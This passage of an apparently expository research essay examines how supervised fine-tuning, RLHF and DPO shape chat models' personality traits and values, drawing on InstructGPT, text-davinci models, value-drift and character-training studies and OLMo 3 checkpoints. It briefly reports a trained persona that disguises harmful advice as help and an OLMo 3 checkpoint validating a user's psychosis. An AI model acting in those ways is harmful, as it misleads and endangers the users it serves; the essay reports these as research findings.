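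The similar scores of the two SFT checkpoints are less informative for the same reason. Tulu 2 and Mistral's SFT checkpoint both learned largely from OpenAI's chat models, so we expect them to resemble each other whether ChatGPT got its manner from contractors or from raters. Their similarity shows that the demonstrations matter, but it doesn't help us find *h*.

The InstructGPT results provide limited evidence, because contractors wrote the replies used in its SFT stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives average scores for the base models, the SFT models and the finished assistants. "Appropriate" is the share of replies that labelers considered suitable for a customer assistant. Lower scores are better for toxicity and invented facts.

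| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |
| Toxicity | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Invented facts | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

About three quarters of the improvement in appropriateness and over 90 per cent of the fall in toxicity had appeared by the end of SFT. This suggests that human demonstrations can account for much of a model's manner, and that *h* might be fairly close to Tulu 2's actual score. RLHF made much more difference to truthfulness, so the demonstrations didn't simply improve everything. But appropriate replies aren't necessarily agreeable. The labelers who judged the replies also came from the team that wrote the demonstrations, and they may have preferred a style they recognised as their own.

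### OpenAI's older models

Four older OpenAI models come closer to a natural experiment. OpenAI introduced davinci-instruct-beta as its first instruction-following version of GPT-3, then released text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. For months, outsiders could use these models without knowing exactly how they differed. OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, and readers quoted it in the comments on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

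| Model | Later training |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT on human-written demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 and 002 | SFT on human-written demonstrations and on highly rated model replies |
| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning from a reward model, using an algorithm called PPO |

OpenAI called the middle method FeedME. Labelers rated model-written replies from 1 to 7, and OpenAI fine-tuned on the replies that scored 7, along with human-written demonstrations. FeedME used the usual SFT loss, but the labelers' ratings determined part of what the model imitated.

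Selection of this kind can change a trait without reinforcement learning. Suppose half of a model's replies are warm and half are curt, and labelers give top marks to 20 per cent of the warm ones and 10 per cent of the curt ones. Two thirds of the top-rated replies will be warm. If a new model learns to match that proportion and OpenAI repeats the process, the share rises to 80 per cent, and after a third round it is 89 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of a warm reply by the ratio of the rates at which warm and curt replies get top marks, here 2. This happens even if the labelers aren't looking for warmth, as long as they give warm replies top marks more often.

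It also matters which models wrote the replies that labelers rated. A reader of the *Update* asked Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, about this. He answered that the replies came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained them. If some of them had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 would have the same confound as Tulu 2. If they had learned only from human demonstrations, the ratings would be the main way for preferences to influence text-davinci-002.

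Testing the models in sequence would still have been worthwhile. A large rise in agreeableness from GPT-3 to davinci-instruct-beta would have suggested that the contractors' demonstrations were the cause, and a rise only at text-davinci-003 would have suggested reinforcement learning. But text-davinci-001 came from GPT-3, whereas 002 and 003 came from the newer GPT-3.5, so a change between 001 and 002 could come from pretraining. OpenAI also noted that models with the same training method might have different training data. Only 002 and 003 seem close enough for a reasonable comparison, and neither was trained on human demonstrations alone.

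Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test now. *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that OpenAI would withdraw all of these models on 4 January 2024. Lee and colleagues evaluated TRAIT using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the models were no longer public by then. They cite a 2023 paper by Bodroza, Dinic and Bojic that, judging by its title, found socially desirable questionnaire results for GPT-3 with limited stability over time. Scores from one model can't show which training stage made it look desirable, and the questionnaires would have had the usual problems with refusals and unstable answers. OpenAI could still run TRAIT on the full sequence of models if it has kept the weights.

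### The mode-collapse correction

One of the better-known mistakes about training stages also concerned text-davinci-002. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as janus, described how predictable the model had become. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few replies, although many others would be reasonable. The essay's original title, which ended in "due to RLHF", wrongly attributed the collapse to that training stage.

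When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, the model kept giving almost the same reply, that the question has no one answer, even at a setting that normally produces varied replies. It often gave individual tokens a probability above 99 per cent. When janus changed part of the reply and let the model continue, in several cases the model returned to the conclusion that each individual must decide whether to believe in bugs. The base model davinci gave much more varied replies.

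The narrowing also appeared in random numbers. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave a fairly even spread, with 42 slightly more common, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more often than other numbers. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded a model for choosing 97, so the narrowing seemed to extend well beyond what the demonstrations or ratings covered, as trait scores apparently do. The answer about bugs also slightly resembles the agreeable profile, since it avoids contradicting anyone.

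RLHF was a plausible cause of the behaviour. A base model predicts text best when its probabilities match the real variety of possible continuations, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a model for concentrating on whatever scores highest. Janus, like many others, had also assumed that text-davinci-002 was the model from OpenAI's RLHF paper, partly because OpenAI called both InstructGPT. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody corrected the assumption.

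After hearing from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, janus removed the claim from the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* and added a correction apologising for helping to spread the error. The observations were still valid, but a different training method must have produced the behaviour. Janus still thought RLHF could cause similar behaviour, citing an OpenAI summarisation model that researchers had trained too hard against its reward model. That model wrote every summary to the same template, with the same misspellings.

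The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause. One reader of the *Update* pointed out that if an RLHF model had written the highly rated replies and already had the same habits, supervised training would only have copied those habits. Another agreed that this was plausible but wanted evidence. In RLHF, the model learns from replies it produces during training, so a habit can reinforce itself, whereas supervised training imitates a fixed set of replies. The second reader suggested training several models with known data and different methods, because outsiders could not know what OpenAI had used to train its models.

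Later comparisons conflict. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some RLHF models with more varied outputs than base models. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression of OpenAI's models, with davinci the most varied, text-davinci-002 less so and text-davinci-003 the least. The commenter said that this was informal and that davinci might not be a fair comparison. Both could be right if the effect depends on the prompt or on how each developer carried out RLHF.

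Janus credited RLHF with behaviour that appeared after supervised training. With personality scores, the opposite mistake is possible. Lee and colleagues credit supervised training with Tulu 2's profile, and the scores did change during that training, but the habits may come from RLHF on the models that wrote the demonstrations. In both cases, knowing the last training method is not enough to identify the source of the behaviour.

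### The same base model with different writers

The most direct way to estimate *h* is to fine-tune copies of one base model on replies by different writers. Wang and colleagues did this with the original LLaMA, but they measured capabilities and the quality of replies instead of personality traits. They trained a separate model on each of twelve datasets, one on a mixture of four human-written datasets, and another on the same mixture plus three datasets generated by OpenAI's models.

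The table shows some of the 13-billion-parameter models. AlpacaEval is the percentage of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003.

| Demonstrations | Writer | Average reply, in tokens | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | people, in research datasets | 31 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | people | 91 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant 1 | people | 213 | 58.1 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9 |
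| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | various chat models | 358 | 70.5 |

The human mixture scored 35.0 and the one with added OpenAI data scored 56.5. But some human-written data did better than machine-written data. Replies by Open Assistant's volunteers produced a far better model than ChatGPT's replies in Baize did. Length predicts these scores better than authorship, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in a reply. A comparison of traits would need to match the replies for length, because longer replies have more room to be polite, and that could be mistaken for an effect of who wrote them.

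Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the best-matched pair. Both have 52,002 examples, and their prompts have almost the same average length, but GPT-4 wrote the replies in the second. Changing the writer nearly tripled the score, although GPT-4 was also the judge and may have scored replies higher when they resembled its own. Both writers had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can show that the choice of writer matters a great deal, but it can't show the effect of using a writer with no preference training.

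Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the first Tulu mixture, in which OpenAI's models wrote about 49 per cent of the examples, and on the second, where the share is about 65 per cent. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text when prompted for it, which is closer to a measure of manner.

| Model size | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.9% | 7.0% |
| 13B | 18.7% | 1.7% |
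| 70B | 0.0% | 0.5% |

At the two smaller sizes, models trained on the mixture with more text from OpenAI's models produced far fewer toxic outputs, without any preference training of Llama 2 itself. A 7B model trained on ShareGPT alone also did much better than the one trained on the first mixture, with 12.6 per cent toxic outputs. We would expect these results if demonstrations transfer the habits of the chat models that wrote them. But the second mixture also had half as many FLAN examples, left out Dolly and allowed much longer conversations. Training on fewer terse answers to academic tasks might improve a small model's replies to hateful requests, whoever wrote the other demonstrations. At 70B there was almost no difference between the mixtures, so a large enough model may depend less on the demonstrations.

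Wang and colleagues released the models they trained on the individual datasets, so a researcher could run a first test of traits without training new models. They could run TRAIT on the LLaMA base model and on the versions trained on Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT. If Open Assistant raised agreeableness about as much as ShareGPT did, human demonstrations would be enough to produce that part of the profile. If only ShareGPT raised it, the earlier training of the chat models that wrote ShareGPT's responses would become a much more likely cause, though the different prompts could still explain the result.

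A proper experiment would collect replies to one set of prompts from people, from a model trained only on human demonstrations, and from the same model after preference training. The researcher would match the three sets of replies for length, fine-tune a copy of Llama 2 7B on each set, and compare the copies' trait scores. The copy trained on human replies would give *h* for those prompts. The two models that wrote the other sets would differ only in preference training, so any difference between the copies trained on those sets would have to come from it.

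## Why preference training often leaves a profile unchanged, and when it does not

Tulu 2's agreeableness barely changed during DPO, while Zephyr's neuroticism rose by 17 points, although both models learned from the UltraFeedback preference data. Preference training can produce either outcome because it depends on the differences between chosen and rejected replies, whereas SFT trains a model to imitate the manner of its examples. If the chosen and rejected replies are equally warm, preference training does little to make the model warmer or colder.

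### The objective and its solution

RLHF trains a chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the SFT model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective, which we can write as a quantity to maximise:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a reply the model writes to it, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that reply. The model in training is *p*, and *q* is the SFT model, which stays fixed. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)) over replies written by *p*. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as *p* more often writes replies that *q* would rarely write. *β* sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

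At the best possible *p*, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. This is true only if *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)) has the same value for every reply to the prompt. Solving for *p* gives:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution multiplies each of the SFT model's probabilities by exp(reward/*β*), so the SFT model's tendencies persist among responses with equal rewards.

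Suppose that 76 per cent of a model's replies are agreeable after SFT and the rest are curt. The table shows what happens if all agreeable replies get one reward and all curt replies get another.

| Agreeable reward minus curt reward | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −*β* | 0.37 | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.1*β* | 1.11 | 78% |
| *β* | 2.72 | 90% |
| 2*β* | 7.39 | 96% |

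If both groups get equal rewards, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels out when *Z* rescales them. If the larger group's reward is higher by *β*, odds of 76 to 24 become about 207 to 24, which raises that group's share from 76 to about 90 per cent.

A TRAIT score could stay flat even in the last two rows, because it doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers an option. It rises only when a considerate option becomes more likely than an inconsiderate one. If the model starts out favoring the inconsiderate option by 60 to 40, the considerate option's reward must be higher by more than 0.4*β*. Preference training may therefore strengthen an agreeable manner without affecting the score.

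DPO has the same solution but needs no reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as *β* log(*p*/*q*) + *β* log *Z*, and *Z* cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, in which a rater prefers one reply to another with probability *σ*(difference in reward), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). If *y*⁺ is the chosen reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one, the loss is:

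*L* = −average of log *σ*( *β* log [*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *q*(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *q*(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

The loss falls as the model makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the SFT model.

In theory, very slight preferences should have large effects. Bhatia and colleagues set *β* to 0.1 for DPO, following common practice. If an agreeable reply's reward is 0.1 higher than a curt reply's, raters pick the agreeable one 52.5 per cent of the time. At the optimum, that slight preference raises the model's share of agreeable replies from 76 to 90 per cent. Real training runs are short and use small steps, so they may stop well before the optimum. If a trait doesn't move during DPO, either the preferences were almost exactly balanced or the training did not go far enough to follow them.

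### Why equally agreeable replies give no push

We can check the balanced case by following the DPO loss through one pair at a time. Let *w* be the share of the model's replies that are agreeable, and suppose training can adjust it through a single number *s*, the logarithm of the odds of an agreeable reply. Raising *s* slightly changes the log-probability of an agreeable reply at a rate of 1 − *w*, and that of a curt reply at a rate of −*w*. DPO responds to the difference between the two replies:

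| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Push on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| agreeable | agreeable | (1 − *w*) − (1 − *w*) = 0 |
| curt | curt | −*w* + *w* = 0 |
| agreeable | curt | (1 − *w*) + *w* = 1 |
| curt | agreeable | −*w* − (1 − *w*) = −1 |

All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the average push toward agreeable replies is proportional to the share of chosen replies that are agreeable minus the share of rejected replies that are agreeable. If both shares are 80 per cent, the push is zero, whether the model starts out giving agreeable replies 20 per cent or 76 per cent of the time.

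SFT on the chosen replies alone would instead move the model towards 80 per cent from either side, because its average push on *s* is 0.80 − *w*. A developer could therefore make a model more polite by fine-tuning it on a set of very polite replies, but leave its politeness unchanged by using the same replies in preference training, each paired with an equally polite but less accurate one.

The calculation treats agreeableness as independent of a reply's other features, which it rarely is. Suppose raters care only about length, not manner, and score a long reply *β* higher than a short one. If 70 per cent of agreeable replies are long but only 30 per cent of curt ones are, 82 per cent of the model's replies end up agreeable.

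An accurate audit of the data would detect this, because the chosen replies would be more agreeable than the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues' audit of UltraFeedback found almost no difference on any trait, but their classifier may have missed a difference. Zephyr may also have generalised from something the classifier didn't label as neurotic.

### Stances after SFT and ordinary preference training

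Bhatia and colleagues tested how much each stage matters by training models on known data at both stages. They measured the models' stances on public issues and call a change in stance during training a value drift. A stance is not a personality trait, since a model can be equally considerate when arguing for or against immigration. But the experiment is useful here because both stages use the same training formulas whatever the replies express.

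The experiments used four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. Each was fine-tuned on demonstrations from either WildChat, with about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, with about 47,000 examples written by text-davinci-003. The fine-tuned models were then trained further on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between replies based on helpfulness and harmlessness.

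For this stage they compared PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that drops the SFT model from the loss. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and trains the model to give the chosen reply a higher reward than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and immigration. The questions come from prompts by people in 75 countries, and one is whether we should close the gates and stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of them checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o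 in about 93 per cent of 25,000 cases.

SFT changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the demonstrations. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within 9 per cent of the training steps. The team saved its first checkpoint at about that point, so most of the change may have happened even earlier. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

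These changes match the training data. GPT-4o classed 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones as supportive. The team looked more closely at 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 per cent were refusals to take a side and the rest were balanced discussions. So the models trained on WildChat had largely picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to give an opinion. That tendency is arguably closer to a manner than to a political view, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to personality.

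Preference training on the ordinary datasets had smaller effects. The table gives the largest change in the probability of any stance after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and say that DPO caused slightly more of them than the other two algorithms. Their figures don't fully support either statement. SimPO moved the stances most on two of the three topics, and a shift of 0.27 is not minimal. On immigration, SimPO lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 0.17. If these figures are for Llama 3 3B after WildChat, as the accompanying graphs suggest, SimPO undid almost half of SFT's effect. The results support the claim that SFT did more than later training, but not that later training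 hardly mattered.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected replies in a pair usually express similar values. To measure the gap, they gave each reply probabilities for support, neutrality and opposition, then calculated the distance between the two replies' probabilities. If the chosen reply has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rejected one has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.14. If one reply fully supports a policy and the other fully opposes it, the distance is 1.41. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs had a distance close to zero.

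This fits the calculation above, in which equal replies give no push. But the average distance doesn't show the direction of the push, which matters for training. If half the pairs strongly favour support and half favour opposition just as strongly, the average distance is large but the pushes cancel. A small gap that always favours the same side could add up over 60,000 pairs. The signed difference in agreeableness between chosen and rejected replies would be a better guide to DPO's effect on that trait.

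The low value gap is also weaker evidence about personality than about politics. According to Bhatia and colleagues, most preference pairs differ in length, tone or writing style rather than in stance. Tone is much closer to agreeableness than a view on abortion is, so preference data could change a model's manner without changing its politics.

### Preference data with a deliberate gap

To find out whether the data or the algorithms had limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues made preference pairs in which the two replies clearly disagreed. For 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one reply supporting a given value and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data with identical text, marking the supporting reply as chosen in one and the opposing reply in the other.

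The next table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The figures come from the topic-by-topic results in an earlier version of the paper.

| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
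| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO changed the model drastically. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the SFT model said it had no personal opinions and set out both sides. After DPO that rewarded support, the model began its answer by supporting access to abortion. After PPO, it still said it had no opinion.

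Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours but moves the model only part of the way towards other stances. The formula gives some reason to expect this, because multiplying a very small probability often leaves it small. A stance with a 1 per cent share needs a reward advantage of 4.6*β* over the alternatives to reach 50 per cent. But the results on abortion go against their conclusion and show that DPO can override what SFT taught if the data contain enough contrast. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so the SFT model must have opposed it in at most 10 per cent of its answers, yet DPO made opposition the dominant stance.

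They attribute PPO's lack of effect to the KL penalty and report larger drifts when they reduced *β*. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the DPO solution contains the same penalty. PPO also differs from DPO in that it learns only from replies the model writes during training. A model that nearly always declines to take sides seldom writes an opposing reply for the reward model to score, whereas DPO trains on such replies from the dataset.

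PPO may have had more effect on models trained on Alpaca, which do take sides. In the earlier version's results, PPO that rewarded opposition raised one such model's probability of opposing immigration by 0.37. But the paper lists the same changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B on every topic. This is probably a copying error, in which case the figure can be correct for only one of them.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more serious problem for the comparison. Bhatia and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for PPO and SimPO, so DPO's rate was 20 times as high. They followed earlier recommendations for each algorithm, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare typical recipes. But some of DPO's apparent strength may come from its larger steps. SimPO's modest drifts may likewise come from its smaller steps, although the team attributes them to its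 margin, since SimPO stops separating the two replies once they are far enough apart. Varying the margin made little difference to the drifts.

Their account of *β* in DPO is also hard to accept. They write that smaller values keep the model closer to the SFT model, and that a test with several values confirmed this. In the formula, however, a smaller *β* allows the model to move further from the SFT model. Their result could still fit the formula if the training was too short, because *β* also scales the DPO gradient, so a low value can slow learning. A developer who wants to protect a personality profile during DPO should therefore not rely on lowering *β*.

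### Training the Big Five directly

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on personality in *BIG5-CHAT*. They used the same replies for SFT and DPO, so both methods trained on the same trait content.

They needed pairs of replies that differed in one trait, so they first fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores. They then steered another model as it wrote replies in everyday social scenarios, adding the fine-tuned models' raw scores for each possible next token to its own. For each of 10,000 scenarios and each of the five traits, they produced one high-trait reply and one low-trait reply, or 100,000 dialogues in all. To train an agreeable model by SFT, they had it imitate the high-agreeableness replies. For DPO, they used those replies as the chosen ones and the low-agreeableness replies as the rejected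 ones.

The table shows agreeableness scores, from 1 to 5, on two questionnaires. In cells with two numbers, the first is the score when the team aimed for high agreeableness and the second is the score when it aimed for low.

| Test and model | No instruction | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | 4.9 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 1.0 |
| BFI, Llama 3 70B | 4.6 | 4.9 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.8 |
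| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 4.6 / 2.3 | 4.0 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 1.2 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 70B | 4.0 | 4.8 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.0 |

Li and colleagues found that DPO was about as effective as SFT overall. In the smaller model, both widened the range on the BFI to 3.8 points, compared with 2.5 for prompting alone. DPO was less reliable for neuroticism. On IPIP-NEO, the 8B models trained with DPO to be high and low in neuroticism scored 3.8 and 3.7, while those trained with SFT scored 4.3 and 2.0.

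The scores overstate the effect of training because the test prompts named the trait and the desired level, in the same format as the training data. In the 70B model, this instruction had nearly the same effect without training. The scores are also close to the ends of the scale, which would hide differences between the methods. Han and colleagues also found that telling a model to adopt a trait can greatly change how it describes itself but barely change how it behaves. The 8B results are better evidence that DPO can move a self-reported trait, because in that model training had an effect beyond that of the prompt.

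Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct models, which had already been through Meta's assistant training, so their experiment can't show how SFT and DPO compare on a base model with no settled character. But they did find that preference training can move an assistant's existing profile in either direction.

The training method also affected reasoning scores. The 70B model averaged 54.5 per cent on the team's reasoning benchmarks without a personality instruction. After training for high agreeableness, it averaged 60.4 per cent with SFT and 49.7 per cent with DPO. With this data and these settings, a developer might therefore prefer demonstrations even if both methods produced the same personality.

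### Training a whole character

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used preference pairs to give assistants a whole character. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a malicious one that disguises harmful advice as help. They applied the method to chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

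In the first step of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character, and the model being trained answers the same prompts normally. DPO treats the in-character answer as chosen and the normal one as rejected. In the second step, the resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is then trained on them with SFT.

The first step has a large gap by design. It also uses the model's own replies as the rejected ones, which changes how DPO works. In the earlier calculation, the push was the agreeable share of the chosen replies minus that of the rejected replies. When the model writes the rejected replies, their agreeable share is *w*, so at the start of training DPO pushes the model in proportion to the difference between the target character and the model's own manner, as SFT does. With UltraFeedback, both replies usually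 come from other models, so the model's own manner doesn't enter the comparison in this way.

Maiya and colleagues tested how well a trained model kept its new character when the previous reply was not in that character. The original assistant answered a question, and the trained model wrote the next reply when the user asked for more. A classifier then tried to identify which of the 11 personas had written the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

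| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only (mostly DPO) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A classifier guessing at random among 11 personas would score about 0.09, so the first step already changed the models' manner a great deal. SFT on the model's own writing then made the change more durable. Maiya and colleagues added a small imitation loss on the chosen replies in the first step, so we can't credit its effect entirely to preferences. Training without that loss would show how much the contrast between replies changes the models' manner by itself.

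They also measured which traits the models tend to express. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. Another model judged which trait the reply displayed, and the team turned 25,000 such choices into a ranking. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The SFT checkpoints built on Llama 2 and Mistral had also become more alike after training on similar demonstrations. Training toward a common target can apparently give different models a similar character when preference pairs supply part of the training, but the 0.87 reflects both steps and doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

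These choices are not Big Five scores, and the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that wrote the chosen replies, so it may have detected its own version of a loving assistant. Even so, the results on malicious and sarcastic personas are hard to reconcile with the view that preference training only refines a character that demonstrations have fixed.

### How much depends on the data and how much on the objective

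In the stance experiments, the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered roughly as much as the choice of data. With DPO, support for immigration rose by 0.02 after training on UltraFeedback and by 0.53 after training on the synthetic pairs that favoured support. With those synthetic pairs, support rose by 0.00, 0.15 or 0.53, depending on the algorithm.

The data probably matter more than the algorithm, because the algorithms were compared at learning rates that differed by a factor of twenty. PPO and DPO also have the same optimal solution if they learn the same rewards. The data determine which way a trait should move, and the algorithm and its settings determine how far it moves. No algorithm will reliably make a model more agreeable if the chosen replies are no more agreeable than the rejected ones and don't differ from them in anything the model associates with agreeableness.

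A small gap in the preference data therefore plausibly explains why Tulu 2's scores stayed flat during DPO, but Zephyr's scores show that such a gap isn't sufficient on its own. A direct test would run DPO twice from Tulu 2's SFT checkpoint with Ai2's settings, using UltraFeedback pairs whose replies are similar in quality but differ in warmth. One run would treat the warmer replies as chosen, and the other the cooler ones. If the two models clearly differed in agreeableness, the original data would be the likelier reason that DPO had left the trait unchanged. If both stayed near 76, the cause would more likely be the training settings or a personality test too coarse to register the change.

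## Stage-by-stage measurements in OLMo 3 and related models

Ai2 published OLMo 3's training data as well as its checkpoints, so researchers can measure how the model's behaviour changed during DPO and then search the preference pairs for a likely cause. Several teams have compared these checkpoints, or models trained on the same data, by measuring which values the replies favour, how readily the model helps with harmful requests, how it responds when researchers steer it towards a trait, and how it plays games with copies of itself. These teams did not use personality tests, but most of their measures cover something an agreeableness score includes, such as politeness, concern for others or compliance.

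### Values in OLMo 3's replies

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model through its training. They define a value as a general consideration, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that influences replies to subjective questions. They used 43,960 queries, each presenting an implicit choice between two of 265 values.

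A longer post on the project, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, explains the scoring. For each query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly opposing (0) to strongly favouring (6) each of the two values. A judge model compared OLMo 3's reply with these samples and rated it on both scales. If the reply got a 5 for one value and a 2 for the other, the first value won that query. The team then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that DPO uses for raters' choices, to the wins and losses. This gives each value a score, and a value 1 point above another should win about 73 per cent of their contests. The scores are relative, so a value can fall in the ranking because others rose, even if replies express it as often as before.

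The team scored five checkpoints: the base model, a version fine-tuned on reasoning demonstrations, the Instruct SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint and the final model after reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most at Instruct SFT and DPO, less during the earlier fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations, and least during reinforcement learning.

Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during Instruct SFT and fell during DPO, while values such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom rose during DPO. The team sorted values into safe and non-safe by reading the rankings, so the grouping is informal. The safe values probably rose during SFT because OLMo 3's demonstrations include sets written specifically for safety. The team also found the model validating a user's psychosis after DPO, which is an extreme form of deference, but they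 give it only as an example.

They suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because OLMo 3's rewards at that stage were all verifiable. This doesn't fit well with Ettinger and colleagues' inclusion of general chat in the stage. Still, the small effect shows that the final version's values were mostly set by the end of DPO.

### What refusals contribute

For some values, the reply that favours them most strongly is a refusal. If a user asks for help copying a protected work, for instance, declining may best uphold intellectual property rights. The team gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample replies that are refusals, and compared these scores with the values' rankings in 12 leading chat models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

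A change in one habit, such as refusing requests, can therefore shift the ranking of dozens of values at once. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of borderline requests after SFT and 10 per cent after DPO. Property rights, age appropriateness and many other values would fall in the ranking, even if the model were just as considerate in ordinary conversation. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the value change during DPO came from OLMo 3 refusing less.

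To reduce this problem, the team made a second version of the test, with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and sample replies without refusals. The values tied to refusal in the first test still tended to move together in the second, though less strongly. So the training stages probably also affect a broader caution that influences what the model recommends when it does answer.

The implications for agreeableness are unclear, because a drop in refusals during DPO could count as a gain on one facet of the trait and a loss on another. Compliance is one facet, and a model that refuses less is more compliant. But altruism and tender-mindedness are also facets, and refusing to help someone hurt another person shows more concern for the victim than answering would.

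### Predicting value changes from preference pairs

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict DPO's effect without running it. They passed both replies in each preference pair through the SFT checkpoint, recorded its internal activations and subtracted those for the rejected reply from those for the chosen one. They also used the sample replies to find a direction in the activations for each value. The prediction for a value *v* with direction *u*ᵥ is:

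predicted change in *v* = average of [*h*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *h*(*x*, *y*⁻)] · *u*ᵥ

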